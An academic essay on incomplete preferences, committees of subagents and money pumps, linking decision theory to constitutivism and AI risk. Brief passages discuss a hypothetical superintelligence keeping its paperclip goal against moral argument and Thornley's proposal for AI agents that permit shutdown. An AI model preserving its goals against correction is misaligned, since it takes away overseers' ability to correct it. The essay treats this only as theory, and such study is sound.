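# Committees of subagents with incomplete preferences, and whether the norms of rational agency bind them

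## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The textbook agent has a single ranking, and for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent. Companies, governments and markets, by contrast, consist of parts with their own goals, and what the whole does depends on whether and how those parts settle their differences. Each such part is a *subagent*. A *committee*, in the broad sense, is any system whose choices follow from a rule applied to the preferences of several subagents.

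Committees are relevant to moral philosophy because of *constitutivism*, the view that some norms apply to every agent because being an agent consists partly in being subject to them. Its best-known defenders, Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and Michael Smith, disagree about which norms these are, though Korsgaard and Smith take them to include morality. If constitutivism is right, even a very strange and powerful agent is subject to some of the same norms as people. But a committee might be good at getting results without being a single agent, in which case it is unclear whether those norms apply to it.

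Suppose a charitable foundation has two trustees, one who cares only about how many children survive malaria and one who cares only about how much tropical forest is left standing. Neither can change the spending plan without the other's consent. The foundation may still be very effective. It hires good people, forecasts well, and moves money quickly whenever a move helps one cause without hurting the other. But while each trustee can say whether they would rather have a thousand more surviving children or ten thousand more hectares of forest, the foundation as a whole has no answer.

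### Preference, indifference and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) starts, as is usual, from *weak preference*. A chooser weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when the chooser regards A as at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the chooser strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent, written A ~ B. If neither holds, the chooser neither prefers one option to the other nor regards them as equally good. This is a *preferential gap*, and preferences with at least one gap are *incomplete*.

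Two conditions on preference come up constantly:

- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. There are no gaps.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A *utility function* assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers where the chooser is indifferent. Any two real numbers can be ranked as higher, lower or equal, so a chooser whose preferences fit a utility function cannot have gaps in their preferences. In the theory, a gamble's value is its *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An even chance of an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0 therefore has an expected utility of 5.

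The classic argument that a rational chooser has a utility function rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and two conditions on gambles. Continuity requires that if one gamble is ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the first. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Any chooser who meets all four conditions ranks gambles as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

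The words "as if" can be read in two ways, because people disagree about what a utility function is. Some philosophers think it corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. Others, including many mid-twentieth-century economists, treat it as a convenient way to record a pattern of preferences. On the second reading, denying that the foundation has a utility function means only that its preferences lack that pattern. This doesn't by itself settle whether the foundation has a mind or is an agent in some richer sense.

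Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can still represent incomplete preferences in one direction. Whenever the chooser prefers A to B, A gets the higher expected utility, but higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Many functions may meet this condition, and a theorist can describe the chooser by the whole set of them. Where there is a gap between A and B, some functions in the set rank A higher and others rank B higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests imagining each function as a "committee member", and in the foundation's case there are actual committee members.

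Gaps are easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the chooser reports no preference. The *small-improvement test* distinguishes them. Suppose someone has no preference between a career in the military (A) and a career as a priest (B). Let A⁺ be the same military career with a slightly higher salary, so the person prefers A⁺ to A. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would also prefer A⁺ to B, because A⁺ is better than something they consider exactly as good as B. Many people would still have no preference between A⁺ and B, which means they were not indifferent between A and B.

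Anyone who still calls this indifference has to give up transitivity, since A ~ B and B ~ A⁺ would then hold alongside A⁺ ≻ A. The foundation behaves like the undecided recruit. If the malaria plan saved a thousand and one children instead of a thousand, the trustee who cares about forests would be no more willing to agree to it.

Philosophers explain such cases in at least four ways. Some think a ranking always exists but is hard to discover. Some blame vagueness in words like "better". Others say the two options cannot be compared. Ruth Chang holds that they can be, but that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. These are accounts of a single person's values, and the first fits a committee poorly, because even if both trustees know exactly what they want, the foundation will have no hidden ranking to discover.

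### Money pumps

The standard argument for transitivity is the *money pump*, a series of offers through which a chooser's own preferences lead it, or allow it, to end up worse off with nothing in return. Suppose a collector prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay a cent for the preferred item. The collector starts with C. A dealer offers B in exchange for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent. The collector accepts each offer because it looks like an improvement. The collector now holds C again and is three cents poorer, and the dealer can start over.

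Someone with incomplete preferences may have no preference between A and B and simply keep whichever they already have. If they decline to trade, they can't be led through a circle of trades, as someone with cyclic preferences can. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on committees, grew out of this difference. It began by asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximize if nobody can systematically exploit them. An earlier essay by the same writer answered that a market of utility-maximizing traders resists exploitation but maximizes no utility function of its own, because its implied preferences are incomplete. Decision theorists disagree about whether a cleverer series of offers could exploit someone with incomplete preferences.

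### Intelligence, goals and the constitutivist reply

An effective system may be effective at pursuing terrible goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the standard statement of this worry, the *orthogonality thesis*: more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, where a final goal is something wanted for its own sake. In Bostrom's deliberately silly examples, a machine with vast intelligence cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making paperclips.

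The thesis has small exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers have in mind. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and observes only that the man could still plan superbly. He also warns that a cognitive system might fail serious normative standards and still be very powerful, and he allows that one could be so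 alien that nothing in it clearly functions as a belief or a desire.

One common objection is that a superintelligence would be good at every kind of reasoning, including moral reasoning, and would therefore see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that it could see this without caring. A machine might write excellent ethics papers and still keep its goal, because changing that goal would result in fewer paperclips.

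The constitutivist reply holds that pursuing *any* goal, even making paperclips, by acting for reasons makes the pursuer an agent, and that agency comes with standards the agent did not choose and cannot disown. An agent that turns people into paperclips would then be violating a standard internal to what it is doing, whether or not intelligence leads to good goals. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because the reply concerns which standards apply to minds rather than which minds are possible. Extending the view to machines is an inference, since Korsgaard, for one, describes action as the plight of human beings.

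### What it is for a norm to bind

Constitutivists usually illustrate their view with chess. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, defines a *constitutive aim* by two conditions: every instance of an activity has the aim, and having it is part of what makes something an instance of that activity. Checkmate looks like such an aim. Someone who moves pieces legally with no interest in checkmate, or even in a draw, is not really playing. Katsafanas would say that a parent who tries to lose to a child is not a counterexample, because the parent is playing a more complicated game in which a further aim overrules the usual one. Norms follow from constitutive aims if we add the modest principle that an aim sets a standard of success and gives reasons for action. A chess player, for example, has a reason to make the move that brings checkmate closer.

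The rules of chess work in a similar way. Luca Ferrero, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), contrasts a weak move with an illegal one. A player who allows an easy checkmate is playing chess badly, while one who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess. Pauer-Studer (2017) points out in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that an opponent will correct a pawn moved crosswise by mistake, and will conclude that the game is over only if it keeps happening.

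Korsgaard's example is a house, which is something organized so that it can serve as a habitable shelter. Anyone who asks why a house *should* provide shelter has not understood what houses are. The function of providing shelter both defines what a house is and sets the standard for judging one. This gives constitutivism much of its appeal, because it seems to end a chain of "why?" questions without relying on mysterious moral facts.

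Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, objects that on this account a building that gives no shelter is not a house at all, rather than a bad house, so the standard for houses does not apply to it. Korsgaard replies that being a house, or an action, comes in degrees. Silverstein answers that the worse a thing is by the standard, the less the standard applies to it. This is a practical difficulty for a committee, because if the norms of agency hold only for things that are already unified agents, a system might escape them by being badly unified.

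Moral constitutivists want norms with more authority than the standards for chess or houses have. This authority must be *categorical*, meaning that it does not depend on what the agent happens to desire, and *robust*, meaning that it puts real pressure on the agent to comply and does not merely supply a grade. The rules of chess are not categorical in this sense, because a player who dislikes them can stop playing. A standard for judging something may also fail to be robust, because it does not automatically give anyone a reason to act. In Ferrero's example, somebody is about to use a perfect knife as a weapon, and there may be every reason to destroy it even though it is excellent as a knife.

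Here, a norm *binds* a system when it applies to the system with authority, whatever the system wants. A system can still violate a norm that binds it, as people do when they break binding promises, and a constitutivist has to allow for bad actions as well as good ones. Korsgaard argues that the norms of agency have this authority because agency, unlike chess, is not optional for creatures like us. Even asking whether to act is something an agent does.

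### The argument

We can now state the worry about committees as a short argument. A *composite optimizer* is a system of several goal-directed parts that together steer outcomes effectively, as the foundation's parts do.

1. Certain norms, perhaps moral ones, bind every rational agent as such.
2. A composite optimizer can keep incomplete preferences without anyone being able to exploit it.
3. Such a system is not a rational agent in the sense of premise 1.
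4. Such a system can still be capable enough to be dangerous.

So constitutivism gives no assurance about it.

The conclusion is only that constitutivism, by itself, does not show that moral norms bind the foundation. They might still bind it for some other reason. The second premise is meant to rule out the reply that gaps are a kind of damage that any competent system would repair, becoming a single utility maximizer in the process. The first premise comes from moral philosophy, the second from decision theory and the fourth from writing about artificial intelligence. The third, which connects the others, is an inference that does not appear in any of the works above.

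All four premises are disputed. David Enoch challenges the first by asking why a being that closely resembles an agent should care about being a real one. Constitutivists also disagree about how much they can derive. Some claim to derive all of morality, while Velleman claims to derive only a pressure toward it. The second premise conflicts with expected utility theory, still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which requires complete preferences.

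The third depends on what an agent is. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human feedback cannot be agents because their training forces every value onto a single scale. Sarma holds that a genuine agent will not trade away certain boundaries and stops when something threatens them, and intends this test to cover institutions as well as machines and organisms. By that standard, the foundation's lack of a common scale does not count against its being an agent, although a gap in its preferences is different from a boundary that nobody may cross.

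The fourth premise has opponents too. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a highly capable system could not easily lack the ability to respond to moral features. Another doubt, which applies only to committees, is that subagents that need each other's consent may mostly block each other, in which case the foundation would do very little.

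## How a committee comes to have incomplete preferences

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) introduced the claim that a market can resist exploitation without maximizing a utility function. Wentworth has since changed his mind about how stable such systems are, but his construction is still a good illustration of how a group can have gaps in its preferences when none of its members do.

### The pizza committee

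In Wentworth's example, someone chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. They prefer any topping to none, and both toppings to one. If a pepperoni or mushroom pizza is already on the table, they won't swap it for the other.

We could give the eater a utility function of Aumann's one-directional kind, say 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Swapping the 1 and the 2 would fit the eater's preferences equally well. Wentworth objects that this treats the missing preference as one we haven't discovered yet, when some systems just stay where they are.

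Suppose instead that the eater is a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee follows a *veto rule*: it keeps the present option unless no subagent loses by the change. We can write each pizza as a pair of numbers, with the pepperoni lover's utility first and the mushroom lover's second:

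- cheese (0, 0)
- pepperoni (1, 0)
- mushroom (0, 1)
- both (1, 1)

The committee agrees to swap cheese for pepperoni, because the swap raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The first member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushroom, because that would take them from 1 to 0, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse swap for the same reason. The committee therefore keeps whichever of those two pizzas it has, even though each member can rank all four.

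The unanimity rule prevents the committee from having cyclic preferences. Every change that the committee prefers raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's, so a chain of these changes never leads back to its starting point. Majority voting allows cycles. If three people's rankings from best to worst are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A dealer could pump that committee for money, just like the collector with cyclic preferences.

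The rule also applies only when the committee already has an option it can keep. If the committee has no pizza and a waiter offers pepperoni or mushroom, the rule doesn't determine which it chooses. When a reader raised this case, Wentworth replied that the choice depends on the system's internal workings, which a description of its preferences leaves out.

Economists have studied a similar rule since the 1980s, when Truman Bewley proposed that people with incomplete preferences show *inertia*. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) summarizes the idea: the chooser has a default option and leaves it only for one that the incomplete preference ranks higher. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a cautious chooser who gives up a standard medical treatment for a new one only with good reason.

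### How many members it takes

Wentworth argues that a committee with a veto rule can represent any preferences without cycles, provided there are finitely many options. To build one, we look for coordinates such that the system weakly prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high on every coordinate. Each coordinate is then one member's utility. The smallest number of coordinates needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences.

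The pizza eater's preferences have order dimension two. One coordinate is too few, because it would be an ordinary utility function, which leaves no gaps. The four pairs above show that two coordinates are enough.

If olives are added to the menu, there are eight possible pizzas. Suppose the eater ranks one pizza above another only when it has all the same toppings and at least one more. There is then a gap between olives alone and pepperoni with mushroom, so some member must prefer olives alone. Likewise, some member must prefer pepperoni alone to olives with mushroom. No member minds an extra topping, so the first must also prefer olives alone to pepperoni alone, and the second must prefer the reverse. They must therefore be different members. The same argument applies to mushrooms, so the committee needs at least three members, and one for each topping is enough. With infinitely many options,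 a committee may need infinitely many members.

### Hidden state

Some preferences seem to depend on history. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. If we ignore where the traveller came from, he appears to prefer each city to the other, which would be a cycle.

The cycle disappears once the route counts as part of the outcome. There are then four outcomes, since the traveller can reach either New York or Boston by way of either Washington or Philadelphia. The traveller prefers New York to Boston after going through Washington, and Boston to New York after going through Philadelphia. The traveller has no preference between outcomes with different routes, since no offer made today can change which city the traveller came from.

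Wentworth calls the route a *hidden state*, an internal variable that affects later choices. Preferences that vary with how a system reached its present position are *path-dependent*. We can always remove the path dependence by splitting outcomes in this way, but the finer outcomes then have gaps between them. The system's inability to choose the variable's value is what matters here. Outsiders may be able to observe the variable, so the word "hidden" is slightly misleading.

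### A market with two traders

In a market, the hidden state is the division of wealth. Suppose Ann and Ben buy only apples and bread. Ann's utility from *a* kilos of apples and *b* kilos of bread is a^(3/4) × b^(1/4), so she spends three quarters of her money on apples whatever the prices. Ben's utility is a^(1/4) × b^(3/4), so he spends a quarter of his on apples. Together they have $120 a day.

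| Day | Ann's money | Ben's money | Apples, per kilo | Bread, per kilo | Total apples bought | Total bread bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $100 | $20 | $8 | $5 | 10 kg | 8 kg |
| Tuesday | $20 | $100 | $8 | $5 | 5 kg | 16 kg |
| Wednesday | $20 | $100 | $5 | $8 | 8 kg | 10 kg |

Prices and total wealth are the same on Monday and Tuesday, but total demand is very different. No single utility function that ranks more food above less fits the choices on both Monday and Wednesday. Wednesday's basket would have cost $114 at Monday's prices, so a lone shopper with $120 could have bought it on Monday. Buying Monday's basket instead would show that the shopper preferred it. But Monday's basket would also have cost $114 on Wednesday, so choosing Wednesday's basket that day would show the opposite preference.

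When Ann has five sixths of the money, she and Ben together buy exactly what a single shopper would buy if two thirds of the money went on apples. When their shares are reversed, they buy what a shopper who spent only a third on apples would buy. The market has no preference between these two distributions of wealth, because Ann would refuse to give Ben $80 for nothing and he would refuse to give it back. This is the same kind of gap as the one between pepperoni and mushroom. Wealth can still shift without anyone agreeing to a transfer, for instance if something Ann owns loses value.

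Offers from outside complicate the veto rule a little. If someone offers $5,000 for five shares in a company, the shares can come from any of the traders who hold them, and the traders can divide the money in many ways. Under Wentworth's rule, the market accepts if at least one division leaves no trader worse off. Several divisions may meet this condition, and the traders' preferences don't determine which one happens.

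### Whether economists had already proved it

Economists use the name *representative agent* for an imaginary individual whose choices or preferences stand in for those of a whole population. W. M. Gorman worked out in the 1950s when one exists for consumers facing market prices. As Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, state the condition, there must be a single demand function D such that, at any prices p,

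D(p, y₁ + … + yₙ) = D₁(p, y₁) + … + Dₙ(p, yₙ)

for every way of dividing total income into individual incomes y₁ to yₙ. This holds only if each person's demand rises with income along a straight line and everyone's line has the same slope. At $8 a kilo, Ann buys 3/32 of a kilo of apples with each extra dollar and Ben buys 1/32. Their lines are straight, but the slopes differ, so moving $80 from Ann to Ben lowers total demand by 5 kilos. Gorman later showed that the condition allows essentially two cases. Either everyone has the same tastes and buys goods in the same proportions at every level of income, or preferences are quasi-linear, which in effect means that everybody spends any extra income on the same good.

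Wentworth writes that economists call a market's lack of a utility function the "nonexistence of a representative agent", which makes it sound like an established theorem. A reader who had reviewed the economics literature with a colleague commented that they had found no result that general, only one paper showing that a market's utility function could not have a certain restricted form. Offering a cash bounty had turned up nothing better. The reader thought Wentworth's claim was original, though not hard to show informally.

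Jackson and Yariv's theorems are also more limited than the title of their paper suggests. They concern whether a representative agent can have a utility function from the same family as those of the people it represents. Suppose everyone has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a person's attitude to gambling a given share of their wealth is the same however rich they are. If one person's coefficient is 0.2 and another's is 0.8, the equal-weighted average of their utility functions has a coefficient of 0.5 when consumption is 1 and about 0.24 when it is 100, so its relative risk aversion is not constant.

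For goods that people consume separately, Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative agent of this kind exists only if each person's utility has the form c · x + h(a). Here x is what the person consumes, c is the same for everybody, and h(a) is a constant that depends on the person's type. Hardly any economic model uses such functions. But the theorem does not settle whether a utility function from some other family could represent the group. For shared goods, they point out that an average of concave utility functions is also concave, so a representative agent exists within that very broad class.

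The reader's comment is right about this line of work, but it understates Gorman's result, since his condition already excludes a common demand function in all but special cases. The example of Ann and Ben is enough to prove that markets do not *always* have a utility function, but not to establish a general theorem about which trading systems lack one. Some financial markets do have a representative agent, and Jarrow and Larsson (2018), in *On aggregation and representative agent equilibria*, study when this happens, including when traders have different beliefs or face limits on what they can trade.

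### Committees that gamble

The pizza example involves no chance, but decision theorists usually work with gambles. In that setting, the idea of representing a chooser by several utility functions is much older than Wentworth's essay. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, trace it to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who called the completeness assumption "very dubious" and had such a representation in mind but did not develop it.

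Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the first systematic theory of incomplete preferences. It uses utility functions that assign higher utility to preferred options, though an option with higher utility is not necessarily preferred. Aumann (1964) reported in a correction that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as they do with a finite committee, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one.

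Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok obtained a fit in both directions in 2004. They kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and dropped completeness. They proved that any such preferences over gambles have a set U of utility functions for which

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of gamble p according to u. This is the unanimity test again, with expected utilities in place of utilities. An even chance of a cheese pizza or one with both toppings gives each member of the pizza committee an expected utility of ½. Both members prefer that gamble to a certain cheese pizza, but the pepperoni lover would veto giving up a certain pepperoni pizza for it.

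Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, examines whether the theorem extends to infinite sets of outcomes when each gamble has finitely many possible results. He proves that it does if the outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but that it can fail if there are too many to number.

Lederman (2023) raises a more basic problem in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Suppose one committee member counts only apples and another counts only oranges. A gamble on a fair coin gives the committee four apples and takes two oranges on heads, and gives four oranges and takes two apples on tails. Each member's expected gain is one fruit, so both approve the gamble. But if either result were offered for certain, the member who loses fruit would veto it.

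Lederman finds this implausible. Under his principle of Negative Dominance, anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He shows that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this principle conflicts with independence and some other plausible assumptions, and he develops a theory that gives up independence. His principle has more force for a single person than for a committee. It seems odd for a person to take the gamble knowing that they won't prefer either result to what they had. This is less puzzling when there are two real members, since each is taking a bet that is good by their own preferences.

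In all these cases the chances are known. For the harder case of uncertainty, Wentworth conjectured that an inexploitable system behaves like a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities and utility function, but he called this a wide-open problem. Decision theorists had already addressed part of this problem. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains that in Bewley's theory, one option beats another only if it has higher expected utility on every probability distribution in some set, as if a panel of experts with the same values but different forecasts all had to agree.

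Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, lets both the forecasts and the values vary. When he drops completeness from a standard set of axioms, some of the resulting utility functions may be *state-dependent*, meaning that the value of a prize depends on how the world turns out. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from choices, because someone who pays a lot for an umbrella may think rain likely or may just hate getting wet. The usual axiom against state-dependence guarantees only that at least one function in the set separates into a probability distribution and a state-independent utility function. Nau needs a stronger axiom to ensure that every committee member has this form.

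Nau's result is close to the committee in Wentworth's conjecture, but Nau assumes independence and continuity, whereas Wentworth hoped to derive the committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the system. Nau also works with one fixed set of preferences, so his theorem does not cover a market whose wealth shifts as it trades.

### Representing a system as a committee

None of these theorems shows that a system with incomplete preferences has parts with their own goals. In the traveller's case, there is a gap between the worse outcome by way of Philadelphia (New York) and the better one by way of Washington (also New York), so some committee member must rank the first above the second. No member may disagree with the preferences the traveller does have, so this member must rank both cities by way of Philadelphia above both cities by way of Washington. By the same argument, another member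 must rank both cities by way of Washington above both by way of Philadelphia. Every committee that represents the traveller includes these two members, and it is hard to believe that anything in the traveller's head corresponds to them.

The same preferences can also fit several different committees. We could replace the two pizza fanatics with two people who like both toppings but disagree about which is better. With utilities of (0, 0) for cheese, (2, 1) for pepperoni, (1, 2) for mushroom and (3, 3) for both, they would approve and veto the same swaps. The voting rule can vary too. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a chooser with several inner selves, each with a set of forecasts. In one version, a self approves an option only if the option does at least as well as the alternative on all of that self's forecasts, and a single self's approval is enough. In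 the other, a self approves if the option does at least as well on any one of its forecasts, but all the selves must approve. With suitably chosen forecasts, the two versions produce identical preferences.

The mathematics doesn't require more than one person either. Leonetti mentions that the functions in U may describe someone unsure of their own future tastes. He also gives the example of a car buyer weighing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Although these criteria are not subagents, a unanimity rule over them would work just like a committee.

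Readers of a later essay on such committees argued about what follows from this. One pointed out that missing information or limited computing power may cause gaps in a system's preferences without any subagents. Another replied that the committee was meant as a *descriptive* model, which reproduces a system's choices, and not as a *mechanistic* one, which identifies its working parts. The first reader agreed that any incomplete preferences could be modelled this way, but said this does not justify conclusions drawn from the model's inner workings. For example, two real trustees might threaten each other or strike a bargain, which cannot happen if the trustees exist only in the model.

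Wentworth accepts that behaviour and architecture are different, but suspects that they usually go together in evolved systems. If a system consists of subagents with vetoes, evolution can change what the subagents want without ever creating a preference cycle. But almost any small change to a system that merely acts like such a committee might stop it from acting like one. This is a reason to look for subagents in evolved systems, possibly including human minds, but Wentworth offers it as a conjecture, and finding gaps in a system's preferences would not confirm it.

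## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

A committee with a veto rule has no cyclic preferences, so nobody can pump it for money as the dealer pumped the collector. But its incomplete preferences might still make it exploitable. The foundation has no preference between saving a thousand children and saving ten thousand hectares of forest, or between saving that much forest and saving 990 children. Someone might get it to give up saving the thousand children for the forest, and then give up the forest to save 990 children.

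How serious this is depends on the standard we apply. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) distinguishes two. A system is *unexploitable* if its own preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences leave it free to do so. An opportunistic system never follows a dominated plan, so it is also unexploitable. A system that refuses every trade, however, is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because it avoids sure losses but misses sure gains.

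### Two decision trees

Let A be the malaria plan that saves 1,000 children, A⁻ one that saves 990, and A⁺ one that saves 1,010. Let B be the forest plan. The foundation prefers A⁺ to A and A to A⁻, and has a preferential gap between B and each of the three malaria plans. It starts with A and knows in advance what offers it will get.

- **The souring tree:** The foundation can keep A, which ends the series, or trade it for B. If it takes B, it can then keep B or trade it for A⁻.
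- **The sweetening tree:** The offers are the same, except that the foundation can trade B for A⁺ instead of A⁻.

In the souring tree, the mistake is to make both trades, because the foundation then saves ten fewer children and gets nothing in return. In the sweetening tree, the mistake is to keep A, because making both trades would have saved ten more children. Ending up with B is not a mistake in either tree, since the foundation doesn't prefer any of the malaria plans to it.

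Ruth Chang described the souring tree in 1997. *Why Not Subagents?* relies on a version of the sweetening tree in which someone can swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and then the anchovy pizza for a pepperoni one. This person prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

### Three rules for choosing

Under the veto rule, the trustee who cares about children blocks the trade of A for B in both trees, so the foundation keeps A. This is fine in the souring tree, but in the sweetening tree the foundation misses the chance to save ten more children without any loss to the forest. So if the trustees vote on one offer at a time, the veto rule makes the foundation unexploitable but not opportunistic.

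Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes using incomplete preferences to design artificial agents that let people shut them down. The proposal would be much less useful if gaps in an agent's preferences made it incompetent. Thornley answers this worry with the *Caprice Rule*, which forbids an agent to choose an option if it earlier turned down one it prefers. Otherwise, the agent can choose freely between options that its preferences leave unranked.

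In the souring tree, the Caprice Rule allows the foundation to keep A or trade it for B. If it trades, it has turned down A, so it may not take A⁻ and has to keep B. In the sweetening tree, a foundation that looks ahead sees that it can get A⁺, which it prefers to A, by giving up A. It therefore makes the first trade, and can then choose either B or A⁺. Foresight explains this first trade rather than the Caprice Rule, which only concerns options that the foundation has already turned down.

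Thornley argues that the Caprice Rule never requires a system to choose an option it likes less, provided that strict preference is transitive and the system knows the decision tree and can predict its own later choices. The rule would be less attractive if it did. Suppose the system has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would conflict with the system's preferences only if it excluded B as worse than A, and so required C, even though C is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, and a system with foresight would not have given up A for two worse options.

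Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, applies to whole plans. It builds on a rule for single choices from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The usual rule for incomplete preferences is *maximality*, under which an option is acceptable if the chooser prefers no other available option to it. Bradley's *strong maximality* also excludes an option if the chooser is indifferent between it and an excluded option, including one excluded for this same reason.

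Bradley's example is a teacher who knows each pupil's marks only to within a range:

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as no difference. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's marks overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves those two unranked. If there is one prize, maximality allows the teacher to give it to Ann or Carol. Strong maximality allows only Ann, because Carol ranks equally with Bob, who ranks below Ann.

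Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a system may follow a plan if:

1. the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
2. no other acceptable plan strictly dominated it at an earlier point.

At the start of the souring tree, the plans that lead to A and B are acceptable, but the plan that leads to A⁻ is not, because A dominates A⁻. Once the foundation has traded for B, it can no longer get A, so A⁻ meets the first condition but still fails the second, because A dominated it at the start. In the sweetening tree, the plan that leads to A is unacceptable from the start because A⁺ dominates A, so the foundation makes the first trade and may end up with either B or A⁺.

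| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, one offer at a time | A | A |
| Caprice Rule, with foresight | A or B | B or A⁺ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A⁺ |

A committee can't simply adopt one of the better rules and keep its vetoes. Both rules allow the foundation to stop at B in the sweetening tree, and the trustee who cares about children would never agree to that. She would agree to the two trades as a package, and so would the trustee who cares about forests, since no forest is lost when A⁺ replaces A. But once the foundation holds B, the second trustee would rather keep it. The package therefore works only if something commits both trustees to completing it.

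Wentworth and Petersen discussed a related difficulty in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Wentworth reads a gap as a reason not to trade in either direction, whereas Petersen's rule allows either choice. Petersen replied that the results don't rely on subagents, and that making a group agent out of several subagents differs from making a single agent with incomplete preferences. The proofs therefore show what a system can do if it can follow the rule, but not whether a particular committee can follow it.

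### What different kinds of chooser can rely on

Petersen assumes only a condition weaker than transitivity, called *strong acyclicity* or *Suzumura consistency*. A cycle of weak preferences may not include a strict one, so if A₁ ≽ A₂ ≽ … ≽ Aₙ, then Aₙ ≻ A₁ must be false. The teacher's ranking meets this condition but isn't transitive. Ann ranks above Bob, and Bob ranks level with Carol, but Ann does not rank at least as high as Carol.

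Decision theorists distinguish choosers by how they take future choices into account. A *myopic* chooser treats every choice as its last. Petersen proves that a myopic chooser with Suzumura-consistent preferences is unexploitable under certainty if it applies strong maximality. To force it into a loss, a dealer would need a chain of strict preferences leading to something worse than the starting point, and that chain would complete a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids. But a myopic foundation may still drift from A to B to A⁻ in the souring tree, because its preferences rule out neither step.

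A *naive* chooser considers every available plan, starts on one it finds acceptable, and reconsiders at each step without predicting whether it will stick to the plan. If it uses Dynamic Strong Maximality and faces no uncertainty, any plan it accepts now will remain acceptable, and it will never later accept a plan it would have rejected at the start. Under these conditions, it can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others, which makes it opportunistic.

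The result also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the chooser plans to do afterwards. Betting on the weather meets this condition. The condition fails if someone predicts the chooser's later behaviour and arranges the prizes based on that prediction.

*Sophisticated* choosers predict what they would do later and work backwards, a method called *backward induction*. This is difficult when preferences have gaps, because there may be no single prediction to work back from. Petersen therefore uses a procedure that considers each possible later choice separately, solves the rest of the problem for each, and compares the solutions. A sophisticated chooser can still miss a sure gain under plain strong maximality, but not under Dynamic Strong Maximality. The latter result holds under uncertainty, even when the probabilities depend on the chooser's later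 plans.

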